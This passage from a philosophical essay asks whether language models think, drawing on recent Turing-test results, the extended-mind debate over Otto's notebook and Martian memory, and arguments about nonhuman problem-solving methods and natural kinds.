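The results count against French's expectation that almost any broad set of questions would reveal a machine, at least in short conversations with untrained interrogators. They provide little evidence about whether a machine could pass the tests he designed, because nobody carried those out.

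They do support his view of what the test measures. GPT-4.5's success rate doubled when it played a laid-back teenager, but we have no reason to think the role made it twice as intelligent. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, which is far less capable. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be the human because its rudeness or sarcasm did not fit their idea of an AI system. Jones and Bergen themselves call the Turing test a test of "humanlikeness" rather than a direct test of intelligence.

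### The Martian and the notebook

Another debate concerns memory, where psychologists know a great deal about the human pattern. In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to know in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks in the notebook and finds that the museum is on 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is healthy, recalls where it is. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto already believes that the museum is on 53rd Street before he opens the notebook.

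Robert Rupert objected in 2004 that a notebook lacks the detailed properties that psychologists study in human memory. For example, people tend to remember a word better if they came up with it themselves than if they only read it, but a notebook preserves both equally well. Clark replied that a standard based on such details would also exclude Martians. A Martian might recall every word equally well, and it would be odd to conclude that the Martian remembers nothing.

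We can set out the argument in Clark's reply as follows:

1. A Martian whose memory differs from ours in its details could still have beliefs.
2. The standard for having a belief must therefore ignore those details and consider only the broad role that a stored piece of information plays in guiding behaviour.
3. It does not matter whether the information is inside the head or outside it.
4. The address in Otto's notebook plays that broad role.

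It follows that Otto's notebook holds some of his beliefs. The argument relies on functionalism, the theory that a state is mental because of the role it plays, not what it is made of. The philosopher Michael Wheeler notes that Clark calls the combined position extended functionalism.

Mark Sprevak thinks that functionalism does lead to this conclusion, and to much more extreme ones. He imagines an alien that stores its memories as ink marks inside its body. If the alien remembers things, then so does a person with a diary. If some of the marks had been there since the alien's birth and it had not yet consulted them, we might say that it had innate knowledge. By the same reasoning, someone with an unread encyclopaedia within reach would already know everything in it. Sprevak takes these consequences as a reason to reject functionalism. We might instead look for a mistake in one of the four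 premises.

It is hard to deny that a Martian with a different memory could have beliefs. A blog post, *The evolutionary implausability of outlandish alien cognition* (2013), questions whether creatures as strange as Sprevak's would evolve. But the argument requires only that such a Martian be possible, and a much less exotic one would be enough, such as one that takes equally long to recall old and new facts.

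The premise about location also seems safe. Clark and Chalmers introduced it by saying that if we would count a process as cognitive inside the head, we should count it as cognitive outside. Mark Rowlands complains that critics have misread this as a claim that anything sufficiently similar to an internal process is cognitive. Rupert (2013), in *Memory, Natural Kinds, and Cognitive Extension*, accepts it as a warning against prejudice but thinks it gives no guidance on which processes are cognitive.

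It is less clear that the notebook plays the right role, even by a loose standard. Wadham, in *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind*, argues that the everyday version of functionalism on which Clark relies does not imply that it does. To exclude some external information, Clark and Chalmers suggested that Otto must have consciously endorsed each entry at some point. This condition would rule out the unread encyclopaedia, as well as telephone numbers that Otto could get by calling directory enquiries, an example Rupert used against them. But Rupert argued that the condition undermines their position, because it makes the contents of the notebook depend on something that happened inside Otto's head.

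The most doubtful step is concluding from the Martian's beliefs that a single loose standard applies to everyone. *Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians* distinguishes what makes something a psychological state from what makes it a particular kind of state, such as human belief. Martians could have psychological states that are related to one another in their own way, without meeting the standard for human belief. The entries in Otto's notebook may not be related to his mental states in the human way, and they are not related to any Martian states. We can therefore accept the Martian as a thinker without accepting the notebook as part of Otto's mind.

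This seems to be the best solution, and it separates the question of whether something thinks as people do from the question of whether it thinks at all. The human pattern of recall helps define human memory, but a Martian can lack it and still think. The solution doesn't explain how rich a set of states must be, or how the states must be related, to count as psychological, and Block left much the same question unanswered.

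Rupert says many critics missed that his argument was a dilemma, not a claim that every kind of memory must share the fine detail of human memory. If psychologists define memory in detail, notebooks do not qualify, but if they define it broadly enough to include notebooks, the definition may be too general to explain anything. A theory that covered Inga, Otto's notebook and every possible Martian might contain only the claim that information goes in and comes out later, which would not help anyone predict what Inga will forget.

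### Nonhuman methods in language models

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf call it mechanistic chauvinism to dismiss a language model's strategy as not really competent because it differs from the human one. An example is the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku cannot really add 36 and 59 because it never carries the 1. If its method reliably gives the right answer to new sums, the model is competent at addition.

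We can still criticise a model's method when it fails. A person who shared GPT-4's trouble with counting to 29 would not be competent at counting either. A system can also be competent without thinking. A pocket calculator, for example, is extremely competent at multiplication. Millière and Rathkopf's point therefore removes a bad reason for denying that models think, but it gives no reason to say that they do.

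Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, explains why we should expect machines to work differently. He traces many features of human thought to limits on time, computation and communication. People have to learn quickly because they live for less than a million hours, and their ancestors could not safely see thousands of tigers before learning to recognise one. GPT-3 learned from more than 400 billion tokens. If each token were a word, a person speaking at 150 words a minute would need over 5,000 years to say them all. People also teach and write because they cannot copy what they have learned directly into another brain, whereas a machine can pass its data or its state straight to another machine.

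The limit on computation is the most relevant to effort. A person has one brain with a fixed capacity, and so breaks a large problem into smaller ones. In Griffiths's example, a computer can solve a Rubik's cube in at most 20 moves by using an enormous table of shortest solutions. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves, but they work towards intermediate goals, such as completing one side, and their instructions fit in a short booklet. Griffiths concludes that intelligence does not require setting such goals, because a system with enough computation could plan all the way to the end.

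On this account, where people slow down partly reflects the size of their brains and the shortcuts they have found. A machine with different limits could have a different profile and still be intelligent, though Griffiths calls its intelligence a "different flavor". He also expects machines to resemble people more when they face similar constraints. This may help explain why reasoning models write more on problems that take people longer, since both have some reason to put their effort where it helps most.

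However, the computer with the Rubik's table is very close to Block's machine. It would beat any person, but it is hard to see what thinking it does once somebody has filled in the table. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whom Block quotes, held that the task of intelligence is to avert the explosion of search. If so, a system with unlimited memory and computation would not need intelligence. Perhaps a thinker must face some limits and cope with them efficiently, but this argument does not require those limits to be human. Griffiths's other example, a Go program, is more convincing because it has to choose good moves in positions that nobody could have listed in advance.

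### Our only clear example

The best argument for requiring more similarity is that human thought is the only clear example of thought we have. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke argued that a word such as "gold" refers to whatever has the same underlying nature as the samples people originally called gold. Iron pyrite can look like gold without being gold. If "thinking" works the same way, a system could behave exactly like a thinker without being one, and we would have to study human thought to find out what the system lacks.

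Block accepts some of this. He believes that "intelligence" applies to whatever natural kind human information processing belongs to, assuming that it belongs to a single kind. What else counts as intelligent then depends on how broad that kind is. Mice and whales are both mammals, although their bodies work at very different speeds, and people and Martians might both be thinkers in a similarly broad sense. But someone has to show that such a kind exists. Rupert sees no reason in current cognitive science to believe that cognition is a broad natural kind that could include things like notebooks. He is arguing against the extended mind, but anyone who says that people and language models both think, despite their different methods, also needs to say what the two have in common.

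Even so, the human pattern of effort is a poor candidate for the underlying nature of thought, because it varies between people. Some of the adults Barrouillet and Thevenot timed took no longer over larger sums, but we would still say they were thinking. Practice can also flatten a profile, as it can when people search a memorised list. And people are not the only plausible thinkers. French points out that we ordinarily credit dogs and monkeys with some intelligence, and sparrows and spiders with less, without first timing them on problems.

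The argument is stronger as a point about evidence. When another person solves a problem, we have good reason to believe that they thought about it, because we know that we think and that their brain is like ours. The less a system resembles us inside, the less we can infer from its behaviour. Language models differ from us greatly, and they can learn to sound thoughtful from text written by people, which Martians who had never met us could not do. If a language model's effort rose and fell like ours, that would be weaker evidence of thought than the same match in a Martian, because the model may have picked up the pattern from what we wrote.
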